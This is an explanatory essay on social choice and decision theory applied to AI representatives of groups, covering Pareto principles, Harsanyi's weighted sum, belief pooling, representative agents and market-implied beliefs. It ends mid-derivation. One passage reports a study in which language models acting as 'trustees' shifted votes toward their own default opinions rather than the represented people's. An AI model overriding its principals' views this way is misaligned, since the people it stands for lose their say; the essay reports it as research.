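# Whether AI systems can represent a population with different beliefs and preferences

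## What does it mean for one system to represent people who disagree?

To represent a population is to act for many people who usually differ in what they expect to happen and in what they want. Economists have long asked when one imagined decision-maker can stand in for a whole market, and political theorists have asked what an elected representative owes the voters. The same questions now apply to AI systems that make or recommend decisions for a group. Some of these systems are already running. For example, *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of people.

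Suppose a coastal town lets an AI system decide whether to build a flood wall. The residents disagree about how likely a serious flood is in the next twenty years, and they would lose different amounts in one, since some live on the waterfront and others up the hill. Bakkensen and Barrage (2022) surveyed households door to door in Rhode Island for *Going Underwater?* and found that people underestimated flood risk and that those with different perceptions of the risk had sorted into different homes. Residents on the coast worried less about flooding than their inland neighbours, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Shore Dwellers Perceive Less Risk from Flooding*. The people with the most to lose may therefore be the ones who think a flood least likely.

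### States, beliefs and utilities

Decision theory has terms for stating the town's problem exactly. The system is the *representative*, and the people or organisations it decides for are its *members*. A *state* is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. In a simplified version of the town's problem, there are two states, flood and no flood. A member's *belief* assigns a probability to each state, and the member's *prior* is that belief before any evidence arrives. *Utility* is a number for how much a member values an outcome. An action's *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of its outcomes in each state, weighted by the probabilities of the states.

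One member, Ruth, lives on the hill and gives a flood a probability of 0.8. Another, Carl, lives on the waterfront and gives it 0.3. Without the wall, a flood would lower Ruth's utility by 20 units and Carl's by 50. The wall would prevent all the damage, but the taxes for it would lower each person's utility by 18 units whether or not a flood came. Without the wall, Ruth expects to lose 0.8 × 20 = 16 units, and Carl expects to lose 0.3 × 50 = 15. Both expected losses are smaller than 18, so both would rather not build the wall.

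Under the *ex ante Pareto principle*, if every member, judging by their own beliefs, prefers one option to another *ex ante* (before anyone knows which state has occurred), the representative must prefer it too. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) distinguishes a weak version of the principle from a strong one. The weak version applies only when every member strictly prefers the same option. The strong version also applies when some members are indifferent and all the others strictly prefer the same option, and it requires the representative to be indifferent when every member is.

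A system that seems sensible can violate even the weak version. Suppose it averages the two members' beliefs, which gives 0.55, and adds their utilities, treating those as comparable. It then calculates an expected loss of 0.55 × 70 = 38.5 without the wall, against 36 in taxes with it, so it builds a wall that neither member wants. This happens because the system combines beliefs and stakes separately, which ignores that the member with more to lose is also less worried. Mongin would not consider this a decisive objection to the system, because he denies that agreement based on conflicting reasons should bind anyone.

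A decision is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, if no available alternative would raise one member's expected utility without lowering another's. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies this standard to a single AI agent that serves several people or organisations, and measures each member's expected utility with that member's own probabilities. Even a plan that protects Carl's street and leaves Ruth to pay for it can be efficient, if nobody can make Ruth better off without making Carl worse off. Efficiency therefore doesn't determine how much each member should count. The best-known proposal for deciding that is a fixed weighted sum of utilities, derived by the economist John Harsanyi, but it assumes that the members share the same beliefs.

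All this assumes each member has one exact probability, which is an idealisation. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, imagine the French and British governments judging a European climate policy. One thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10 and 50 percent, and the other thinks it is between 40 and 60 percent. The two governments disagree, but their ranges overlap, so a representative has more room to satisfy both than it has with Ruth and Carl.

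### Three senses of "represent"

Representing a group can mean at least three things: reproducing its aggregate behavior, making good decisions on its behalf, or reflecting how its members' views vary. A system that does one of these perfectly can still fail at another.

Economists usually have reproducing in mind. Their *representative agent* is an imagined decision-maker whose choices match a group's combined choices, such as the total amount of each good it buys. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, relays an example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative matches a group's purchases but not its preferences. Two consumers receive fixed shares of a total income, and a single utility-maximiser would make the same purchases as the two combined. Yet this representative prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, while both consumers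 strictly prefer *b* to *a*. This can happen because the representative matches only the pair's total purchases, which don't show how much each consumer got. In the same way, a model could predict the town's combined spending on pumps and insurance exactly and still rank flood plans in the opposite order from every resident.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) study language models that stand in for individuals in a group discussion. They argue that a good stand-in leads the group's procedure to outcomes worth as much to the participants, on average, as those the real person's participation would have produced. They reject the test of whether a stand-in copies what the person would say, because it can be too strict about phrasing that doesn't affect the group's decision and too lenient about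 small errors that compound over several rounds of discussion. Judging stand-ins by outcomes comes closer to protecting people's interests, but it takes the procedure as given, so if the town's meetings reliably produce bad flood plans, a perfect set of stand-ins will produce equally bad ones.

People have long disagreed about whether someone who decides on behalf of others should act as a *delegate* or a *trustee*. A delegate does as the constituents would do, while a trustee uses independent judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them this independent judgement. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice matters when the representative is a language model. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans, and four models of that generation then voted on policy proposals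 on these people's behalf. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored how a "yes" and a "no" would affect the person's welfare over shorter and longer periods, and the vote went to the option with the higher weighted total.

Average support for increasing immigration was 59 percent under the delegate instructions and 92 percent under trustee instructions that put most of the weight on the long term. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. Experts broadly agree on the need to cut emissions, so the trustee looks better informed on that issue. They have no such consensus on immigration, where the trustee votes moved towards the models' default answer, the one they gave when not asked to represent anyone. Across the contested policies, GPT-4o's agreement with its own default answers rose from 63 to 83 percent. Because the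 voters were invented, the experiment cannot settle which role would serve real people better, but it does show that a model told to decide on someone's behalf can vote differently depending on which role it is given.

In the flood wall case, a delegate uses Carl's estimate of 0.3, while a trustee might replace it with a hydrologist's. The ex ante Pareto principle fits the delegate's approach because it takes the members' beliefs, and also their preferences, as they are. Mongin objects that what a person prefers can differ from what is good for them. For example, a smoker can prefer to keep smoking although quitting would be better for them overall.

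A system can also mirror the population's range of views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if it is as likely as the population to give each response to a given prompt. If 60 percent of the town would call the wall a waste of money, so would 60 percent of the model's answers. This is useful for piloting a survey but not for deciding whether to build the wall, because acting on one sampled answer would amount to letting a randomly chosen resident decide. If a system instead always returned one well-judged decision, nobody could learn from it that the town was split. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a study of AI "digital twins" that stand for individual citizens, describes the challenge as combining preferences into a collective representation without reducing the group's internal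 diversity.

### Different information and different priors

Ruth and Carl may disagree because they have seen different evidence. If Ruth has read a century of river records and Carl has not, showing him the records may resolve their disagreement. But they may both have read the records and disagree because Ruth thinks past floods are a poor guide to flooding in a warming climate, while Carl trusts the long run of data. In that case they started from different priors, and they may still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

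Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

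The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between Ruth and Carl. Ruth would arrive at the same probability for a flood from any private evidence consistent with that common knowledge, so her number must also be the probability of a flood given the common knowledge alone. The same is true of Carl's number. Because they share a prior, there is only one such probability, so their numbers must be equal.

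Aumann's example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Two people each privately see one toss. The one who saw heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who saw tails puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, one exchange may not be enough, because a report of 1/3 could come from a single toss or from one head in four tosses. But if they keep exchanging revised figures, they eventually agree.

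The argument depends on the assumption of a common prior. Harsanyi defended this assumption, arguing that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure. He pointed out that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, which might count against the assumption, though they might also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. He added that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way to exchange information, but not when people's priors differ.

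Critch and Russell assume that the members know one another's beliefs, have already revised their own in response, and still disagree. Ruth and Carl are in this position because they have told each other everything they know, and their figures are still 0.8 and 0.3.

Machine learning often assumes the opposite. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), methods for aligning AI systems with human preferences treat conflicting judgements as noisy observations of one underlying truth. That is defensible for two readings of a river gauge, but it is a poor way to treat Ruth and Carl's disagreement, because they have different stakes in the wall and neither has made a mistake.

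### Turning two forecasts into one

A representative that needs a single probability can compute one from the members' probabilities with a *pooling* rule. Dietrich and List note in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that the members need not adopt the result as their own opinion. Members can treat it as a compromise that applies only when someone acts for the group, which is enough for the town.

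The *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one. With equal weights it gives

$$P(\text{flood}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55.$$

The *logarithmic pool* takes a weighted geometric average for each state and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With equal weights, the flood state gets √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.490 and the no-flood state gets √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.374. These sum to 0.864, so

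$$P(\text{flood}) = \frac{0.490}{0.864} \approx 0.567.$$

The two rules nearly agree here, but they diverge when someone is certain. If Carl thought a flood impossible and Ruth still gave it a probability of 0.8, the linear pool would give 0.4, but the logarithmic pool would give zero whatever probability Ruth chose.

The choice of weights depends on what the pool is for. Dietrich and List contrast an epistemic aim, under which better forecasters should count for more, with a procedural aim, under which the pool should represent members fairly and equal weights seem natural. Under either aim, pooling does not replace sharing evidence. If each person in the coin example saw a different toss land heads, each would say 2/3 and either pool would return 2/3, but someone who had seen both tosses would say 3/4.

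A designer can openly build a pool into the representative, but other systems may contain no explicit forecast. If such a system's choices look like those of a single expected-utility maximiser, an observer can look for the one set of probabilities that would explain them. Those probabilities are the system's *effective belief*, and they need not match either pool or any member's opinion.

### Trading on a disagreement

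Members can also bet on their disagreement instead of resolving it. An *Arrow-Debreu security* is a contract that pays one unit if a named state occurs and nothing otherwise. If a unit of money is worth the same to Ruth and Carl with or without a flood, Ruth values the flood contract at 0.8 and Carl values it at 0.3. If Carl sells it to Ruth for 0.5, Ruth expects to gain 0.3 and Carl expects to gain 0.2, each by their own probabilities. In practice, Carl has a house on the waterfront and would need money most after a flood, so Carl might want to buy the contract despite thinking a flood unlikely. If the two had differed only in their information, Carl could have learned something from Ruth's eagerness to buy and might have withdrawn the offer.

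A market is *complete* if its members can trade claims on every state. With only two states, one contract for each is enough, and the prices of the two contracts, scaled to sum to one, closely resemble probabilities for the states. A real town faces many more states, because the height of the water, the month of the storm and how long the harbour stays closed all matter to somebody. If residents can buy cover only for damage to buildings, the market is incomplete. A fishmonger who fears a long harbour closure has no contract to buy, even if a neighbour who thinks that unlikely would gladly sell one.

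## When can people with different preferences be treated as one agent?

Suppose Ruth and Carl now both accept a hydrologist's estimate that the probability of the flood is 0.5, but their stakes are the same as before. Without the wall, Ruth expects to lose 10 units of utility and Carl expects to lose 25. With it, each loses 18, so Ruth opposes the wall and Carl wants it. The ex ante Pareto principle can't determine whether to build the wall, because it applies only when no member objects. A representative needs some other way to weigh Ruth's loss against Carl's gain.

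### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 Harsanyi proved that the representative has surprisingly little choice about the form of this trade-off. He assumed that every member maximises expected utility, that the representative does too, and that the representative is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It follows, as d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, put it, that the representative's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. For the town,

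$$W = w_R U_R + w_C U_C + c.$$

The wall lowers Ruth's expected utility by 8 and raises Carl's by 7, so the representative builds it if $7w_C$ is greater than $8w_R$. It doesn't build the wall if the weights are equal, but it does if Carl's weight is 20 percent higher than Ruth's.

It isn't obvious why the utilities have to be added, rather than multiplied, say. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people and some fruit, and the same steps work in the town. Suppose the council can repair Ruth's road, Carl's pier, both or neither, and each of them cares only about their own repair. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads means both repairs and tails means neither. In the second, heads means the road alone and tails means the pier alone. Ruth has a one-half chance of getting her road either way, and Carl has a one-half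 chance of getting his pier. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the representative must be too. Since the representative maximises expected utility,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{both}) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{neither}) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{road}) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{pier}).$$

If repairing neither counts as zero, the value of repairing both is the value of the road plus that of the pier. When a decision affects only Ruth, the representative has to rank the gambles as she does, so it values her road at a fixed multiple of her own utility from it, and that multiple is her weight.

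People who reject the conclusion often object to this comparison of coin tosses. The first toss serves Ruth and Carl equally well however the coin lands, while the second always serves one of them worse than the other. Someone who cares about equality of outcomes may prefer the first, but then has to give up the ex ante Pareto principle for gambles. Other critics deny that the representative should maximise expected utility. Suppose the town has one spare pump and the representative is indifferent between giving it to Ruth and giving it to Carl. Expected utility theory then requires it to be indifferent between tossing a coin for the pump and handing it to Carl, but the economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the toss is fairer.

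Someone who accepts all the premises still has to find the weights. Harsanyi's original indifference condition doesn't guarantee positive weights, so a representative could satisfy it and still count Carl's gains as losses. The strong Pareto principle rules this out. The weights may also not be unique. If Ruth and Carl had identical preferences, any division of weight between them would produce the same ranking. A more serious problem is that the weights depend on the scales of the utilities. Multiplying all of Carl's utilities by ten doesn't change his preferences, but his weight must then be divided by ten to keep the representative's decisions the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how a unit of Ruth's utility compares with a unit of Carl's.

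d'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding a condition of anonymity, under which the ranking doesn't change if members swap utility levels. This treats people impartially, but only once their utilities are on a common scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) takes another route to equal weights, using "polar" options, each of which is best for one member and worst for everyone else. If every member's utility runs from 0 for the worst option on the menu to 1 for the best, a representative who is indifferent between the members' polar options must weight them equally. A scale tied to the menu has a cost, though. If the council adds an option that Carl likes far more than any other, the differences between all his other options shrink, and they count for less in the total.

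Scholars also disagree about what the sum measures. Harsanyi took it as support for utilitarianism, the view that a society should maximise total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem only describe people's choices among gambles, and that no one has to use them to measure welfare. John Weymark added that other numbers could represent the same preferences, and that with those numbers the representative's utility might not be a sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a partial reply. They start with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by total well-being. If this ranking can extend to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions, then the well-being numbers must be utilities whose expected value the members maximise. Anyone else who meets the conditions will then maximise a weighted sum of well-being.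 A critic can still deny that the ranking extends in this way, and the argument doesn't make the weights equal.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the Pareto condition nearly holds, the representative's utility is still nearly a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This matters because a learned system is unlikely to respect every unanimous preference exactly. The theorem depends much more on the assumption of shared beliefs. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) restates Mongin's 1995 result that a representative that satisfies the Pareto condition must copy one member's preferences unless all members have the same beliefs or the same utilities.

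### One consumer in place of many

To use Harsanyi's sum, a representative has to know how each decision affects each member. But economists often want to predict a town's purchases using only prices and the town's total income, as though the town were one consumer.

In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out when this is possible for every way of dividing the income. If $D_R$ and $D_C$ are the amounts Ruth and Carl buy at prices $p$, there must be a single demand function $D$ with

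$$D(p,\, y_R + y_C) = D_R(p, y_R) + D_C(p, y_C)$$

for all incomes $y_R$ and $y_C$. Suppose Ruth spends 10 cents of each extra dollar on flood pumps and Carl spends 30. Moving $1,000 from Ruth to Carl raises the town's spending on pumps by $200, although its total income hasn't changed. No function of total income can track that. To avoid the problem, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, however rich or poor they are. On a graph of spending against income, the members' lines must therefore be straight and parallel. They can still differ in height, so Carl could spend $500 more on pumps than Ruth at every income.

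Few populations meet this condition. Gorman later showed that it essentially requires either that the members have identical preferences and spend the same share of their budgets on each good at every income, or that each extra dollar always goes to one particular good (summarised by Jackson and Yariv, 2018, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*). *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) finds a similar condition for automated exchanges, where traders swap assets with a shared pool on terms set by a fixed formula. One utility function can reproduce the traders' combined behaviour from every starting point only if they have common preferences of the first kind.

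Gorman's condition is strict partly because it has to hold for every distribution of income. *Beyond the Mean* (2024), discussing Jerison's work, notes that much weaker conditions are enough if a fixed rule divides the income. But a representative that exists under these weaker conditions is more reliable for predicting the group's purchases than for judging its welfare. The economists Dow and da Costa Werlang showed in 1988 that such a representative may prefer situations in which every member is worse off.

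Without such conditions, a group's behaviour can be almost arbitrary. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this in the early 1970s for *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to buy at given prices minus the amount they already have. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, almost any smooth pattern of excess demand could come from some set of rational consumers, at least away from prices near zero. The pattern only has to keep the total value of what people want equal to the value of what they have, and stay the same when all prices double. The group may therefore buy bundle A when it could have afforded B, and later buy B when it could have afforded A, which no single consistent consumer would do. The market may also have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand.

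Later work showed that neither half of Gorman's "identical and proportional" condition is enough alone. In 1976 Mantel showed that the same erratic behavior can arise when every consumer spends in fixed proportions but the proportions differ between people. In 1986 Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch found it among consumers with identical preferences and unequal incomes. These proofs show only that such populations could exist, so a real town might not behave erratically. But they do mean that the rationality of each resident is no evidence that the town as a whole will act like one rational consumer.

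### A planner who reproduces the market

A market can reach an efficient outcome even when its members' preferences fail Gorman's test. Under standard assumptions, any efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights called *Pareto weights*. In 1960 Takashi Negishi used this fact to describe an imaginary planner who picks the allocation that a competitive market reaches.

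Delong, in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, derives the weights in a few lines. Let $m_R$ and $m_C$ be the marginal utilities of wealth, meaning the utility that one more dollar would bring to Ruth and to Carl. A planner goes on shifting dollars between them until the last dollar adds the same weighted utility in either place, so that $w_R m_R = w_C m_C$. For the planner to leave the market's allocation alone, the weights must satisfy

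$$\frac{w_R}{w_C} = \frac{m_C}{m_R}.$$

A person who gains little utility from an extra dollar, usually because they are already rich, thus receives a large weight. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the subject uses the clearest case, in which utility is the logarithm of lifetime wealth. An extra dollar is then worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth, so each person's weight is proportional to their wealth. If Ruth has $50,000 and Carl has $150,000, the planner counts Carl's utility three times as much as Ruth's.

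Suppose a tax moves $50,000 from Carl to Ruth, leaving each with $100,000. The weights that match the new allocation are equal. A planner who kept the old weights of one to three would want to send the money back, because under those weights the original division of the $200,000 is the best one. So the planner who represented the market before the tax can't represent it afterwards, even though Ruth's and Carl's preferences haven't changed.

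This matters in climate economics, where several regional models use Negishi weights, including RICE, which William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published in 1996. According to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025), RICE adjusts the weights in every period so that an extra dollar of consumption counts the same in every region. Its optimal policy therefore has one carbon price for the whole world, and the model counts no benefit from transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Some modellers defend the weights as a way to find the best policy when large transfers won't happen. Equitable Growth rejects that defence, arguing that a good government should weight everyone's utility equally even if it can't redistribute income. The same objection would apply to an AI representative that learned its priorities only from market outcomes, because it could reproduce those outcomes accurately while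 giving Carl three times Ruth's weight for being three times as rich.

### Representatives of the same type as their members

Economic models often give a group's representative agent the same kind of utility function as an individual, with a single number for its caution or patience. This is a stronger assumption than that the group has some utility function, and Jackson and Yariv found that it almost never holds for a varied population.

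One of their examples concerns a reward that the members share, so that everyone enjoys the same amount $x$. Each member has *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that their attitude to a gamble on a given percentage of the reward is the same whether the reward is large or small. A member with coefficient $a$ has the utility

$$V(x;a) = \frac{x^{1-a} - 1}{1-a}.$$

Let Ruth's coefficient be 0.2 and Carl's 0.8. Offered an even chance of 100 or nothing, Ruth would accept about 42 for certain instead, and Carl would settle for about 3. If the representative adds their utilities with equal weights, its own coefficient is

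$$R(x) = \frac{0.2\,x^{-0.2} + 0.8\,x^{-0.8}}{x^{-0.2} + x^{-0.8}}.$$

The representative's coefficient is 0.5 at a reward of 1, halfway between the two members' coefficients, and about 0.24 at a reward of 100. It changes because the formula weights each member's coefficient by their marginal utility. At a reward of 100, another unit adds about 0.40 to Ruth's utility but only 0.025 to Carl's, so the representative is nearly as bold as Ruth. At a reward of 0.01, Carl's marginal utility is larger than Ruth's, and the coefficient is about 0.76, close to that of the more cautious Carl. A designer who used the simple average of 0.5 at every reward would make the representative too cautious about large rewards and too bold about small ones.

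Differences in patience raise the same difficulty, as Jackson and Yariv showed in an earlier paper. Suppose Ruth values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit now, and Carl values it at 0.5 times. If the representative weights them equally, delaying a benefit from now to next year reduces its value to 0.7 times what it is now. Delaying it from year 10 to year 11 reduces it only to about 0.9 times its year-10 value, because Carl cares so little about either year that Ruth effectively decides. Today the representative would therefore choose 125 units in year 11 over 100 in year 10. But if it starts again with equal weights when year 10 arrives, it will take the 100, a reversal that neither Ruth nor Carl would make alone.

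For shared goods in general, a representative of the members' type exists only if the utility function has the form $V(x;a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x)$, so that the personal parameter $a$ does no more than scale one fixed function of the outcome. For private goods, where each member has their own share, the condition is much harsher. Jackson and Yariv require the representative's utility from the average allocation to equal the average of the members' utilities. If some of Ruth's share goes to Carl, the average allocation doesn't change, so the average utility can't change either. An extra dollar must therefore be worth the same to everyone at every level of wealth. This leaves only

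$$V(x;a) = c \cdot x + h(a),$$

which is linear in the allocation, with the personal parameter entering as a separate constant. Nobody with such a utility function is averse to risk, and the differences between members have no effect on what they choose.

The paper's title is broader than its theorems, which rule out a representative with the same type of utility function as the members but don't rule out representing the group with another single utility function. In the example of the shared reward, the sum of Ruth's and Carl's utilities is a utility function, but it doesn't have constant relative risk aversion. Jackson and Yariv point out that a weighted sum of concave functions is always concave, so a population of risk-averse people sharing a good does have a risk-averse representative. For private goods, a representative that controls how the total is divided and keeps its Pareto weights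 fixed can also have a single utility function, which rates each total by the highest weighted sum of the members' utilities that the representative could achieve by dividing it.

### Vetoes and contracts

Real markets have no planner who holds the weights fixed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth once argued that this leaves a market without a utility function, even if every trader has one. Each trader can refuse a deal that would make them worse off, so the market accepts a trade only when nobody involved vetoes it. Such a market passes the usual test of consistent preferences, because outsiders can't lead it through a cycle of trades that leaves it with the same goods and less money. But its response to an offer depends on who owns what as well as on its total holdings.

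Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, disagreed and wrote up their argument as a dialogue about two traders, Alice and Bob. Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. As a simplified example, suppose they own 90 of each in total, and an outsider offers 30 peppers for 20 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything and a given percentage change in peppers matters twice as much to her as the same change in mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything and has the opposite tastes, he refuses. No utility function defined on the totals alone can explain both responses.

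Soares replied that the totals are the wrong thing to look at, and that a market can have preferences over who gets which goods. Wentworth responded with two offers. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off. Soares answered that sensible traders would accept both, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper and each would have gained one pepper.

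The traders might manage this even if they couldn't pay each other. Suppose they know that a coin toss will decide between two offers, one that gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob one dollar, and one that does the reverse. Both can expect to gain by agreeing in advance to accept either offer. Soares conceded that utilities alone can't determine how to share such gains, because their scales are arbitrary, so the traders also need some common idea of what is fair. He also accepted that in many existing systems, including today's financial markets, members don't make all the deals that would benefit them.

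The argument changed Wentworth's mind. He and David Lorell set out the new position in *Why Not Subagents?*, where the two of them have to choose a pizza together and each can veto any change from the one they have. Their utilities are:

| Topping | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose two people both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with either. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. We can't treat this lack of preference as a tie. If mushroom tied with anchovy and anchovy tied with pepperoni, mushroom would also tie with pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni.

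They can do better with a contract. Wentworth gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell gives up his on moves from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of move is likely to come up more often than the other, they can let a random draw decide whether each veto lapses, and set the probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which suits both. Once both vetoes have lapsed, the pair ranks the toppings sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Any weighted sum of the utilities in the table gives the same order, as long as neither person counts more than twice as much as the other. The pair therefore now has a ranking of Harsanyi's kind, though in harder cases they would have to bargain over the weights.

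Researchers still disagree about whether members must complete their preferences in this way to avoid waste. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, attributed the problem to the pair considering each offer without thinking about the next. Thornley proposed a rule that a group should look ahead and never follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence would be at least as good for every member and better for someone. Under this rule, a group that knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will do so, but it can still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni in other situations. Wentworth replied that the rule requires knowing in advance which trades will be available, and that he and Lorell don't know, when someone offers them anchovy, whether anyone will offer pepperoni later.

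Sami Petersen proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a decision-maker with incomplete preferences can avoid plans that are worse by its own standards even when chance affects what comes next, provided it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and plans ahead. Petersen also shows that if the decision-maker meets options it had never thought of, its preferences may become more complete in practice, but only up to a limit. The case for a single utility function is therefore strongest for a group whose members can't foresee their choices but can sign binding contracts.

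We can still precisely describe a representative for people who keep their vetoes. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to members and planners who each have a set of utility functions and prefer one option to another only when every function in the set agrees. Under the Pareto principle, each function in the planner's set must be a weighted sum of utilities drawn from the members' sets. A committee with vetoes is a special case, since a change helps someone and hurts nobody exactly when it raises every weighted sum with positive weights. Such a committee acts like a representative that has not chosen its weights, and it will often leave things as they are. In the flood wall example, Ruth opposes the wall and Carl favours it, so the committee does not build it.

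The contract in the pizza example also depends on Wentworth and Lorell expecting the same offers. If Lorell expects many chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni and Wentworth expects few, there may be no probabilities that both would accept. They could instead bet on which offers will come, or insure each other against the ones they fear. Wentworth and Lorell suggest such deals might rescue their argument but don't work out how.

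## What would the representative of a complete market believe?

A complete market allows the bets and insurance that Wentworth and Lorell had in mind, because its members can trade a claim on every state. Suppose Ruth and Carl have such a market and return to their own beliefs, with Ruth giving a flood a probability of 0.8 and Carl 0.3. They trade until neither wants to trade any more at the current prices. The market's effective belief is what one person who owned everything that Ruth and Carl own together would have to believe to have no wish to trade at those prices.

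### From prices to a belief

Leaving the wall aside for now, suppose Ruth and Carl each own 100 units of goods whether or not a flood comes, so their total is 200 in both states. Let $q_s$ be the price of the Arrow-Debreu security for state $s$, $p_i(s)$ member $i$'s probability for that state, and $c_i(s)$ the amount of goods that member has in state $s$ after trading. Marginal utility at consumption $c$ is $u'(c)$.

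One more flood claim costs $q_s$ and adds $p_i(s)\,u'(c_i(s))$ to a member's expected utility. If a dollar spent on flood claims added more than a dollar spent on no-flood claims, Ruth would sell no-flood claims and buy flood claims. As she did so, her marginal utility after a flood would fall, and she would stop when a dollar added the same amount in either state. For every member and every state, then,

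$$p_i(s)\,u'(c_i(s)) = \lambda_i\, q_s,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the expected utility that member $i$ would get from one more unit of wealth.

The representative has the same utility function, owns the total $e(s)$ in each state, and has nobody to trade with. It is content to keep what it has only if its belief $P$ satisfies the same kind of equation, which means that

$$P(s) = k\,\frac{q_s}{u'(e(s))},$$

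with $k$ set so that the probabilities sum to one. Zimper (2022), in *Belief aggregation for representative agent models*, shows that such a belief exists for any equilibrium of a complete market, provided that everyone is risk-averse, has a smooth utility function and gives every state some chance. In an incomplete market, many different beliefs can fit the same prices.

If the total is the same in both states, so is $u'(e(s))$, and the effective belief is the two prices rescaled to sum to one. If a flood would destroy some of the total, flood claims are expensive partly because goods would be scarce, and dividing by $u'(e(s))$ corrects for this.

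The correction works only if we know the utility function. Carl might pay a high price for flood claims because he expects a flood, or because he owns a waterfront house and would need the money more after one. *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Gollier, 2003) points out that nobody can separate these two reasons by looking at what people buy, because only the product of probability and marginal utility affects their choices. The formulas below assume that a unit of goods is equally useful with or without a flood.

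### Three utility functions

Suppose first that utility is the logarithm of consumption, so that $u'(c) = 1/c$. The trading condition becomes

$$q_s\,c_i(s) = \frac{p_i(s)}{\lambda_i}.$$

The left side is the amount the member spends on state $s$, so each member divides their wealth between the states in proportion to their probabilities. If Ruth and Carl each have wealth of 100, Ruth spends 80 on flood claims and 20 on no-flood claims, while Carl spends 30 and 70. Together they spend 110 on the 200 units available after a flood and 90 on the 200 available without one. The prices are therefore 0.55 and 0.45, and the effective belief is 0.55. Ruth ends up with about 145 units if there is a flood and 44 if there isn't, and Carl ends up with about 55 and 156.

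In general, the effective belief under logarithmic utility is a linear pool,

$$P(s) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(s),$$

where $w_i$ is the member's share of total wealth. The financial economist Mark Rubinstein published this result in 1976. It still holds if a flood would shrink the total, although the price then differs from the belief. If Ruth and Carl would each have only 80 units after a flood, the flood claim accounts for about 0.60 of the two prices combined, but the effective belief is still 0.55. Anyone who read the price as a probability would overestimate the pair's worry.

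Under *constant absolute risk aversion*, a person's attitude to winning or losing a given number of units doesn't depend on how rich they are. The utility function is $u(c) = -e^{-ac}$, where a larger $a$ means more caution. Taking logarithms of the trading condition gives

$$\ln p_i(s) - a\,c_i(s) = \ln q_s + \text{constant}.$$

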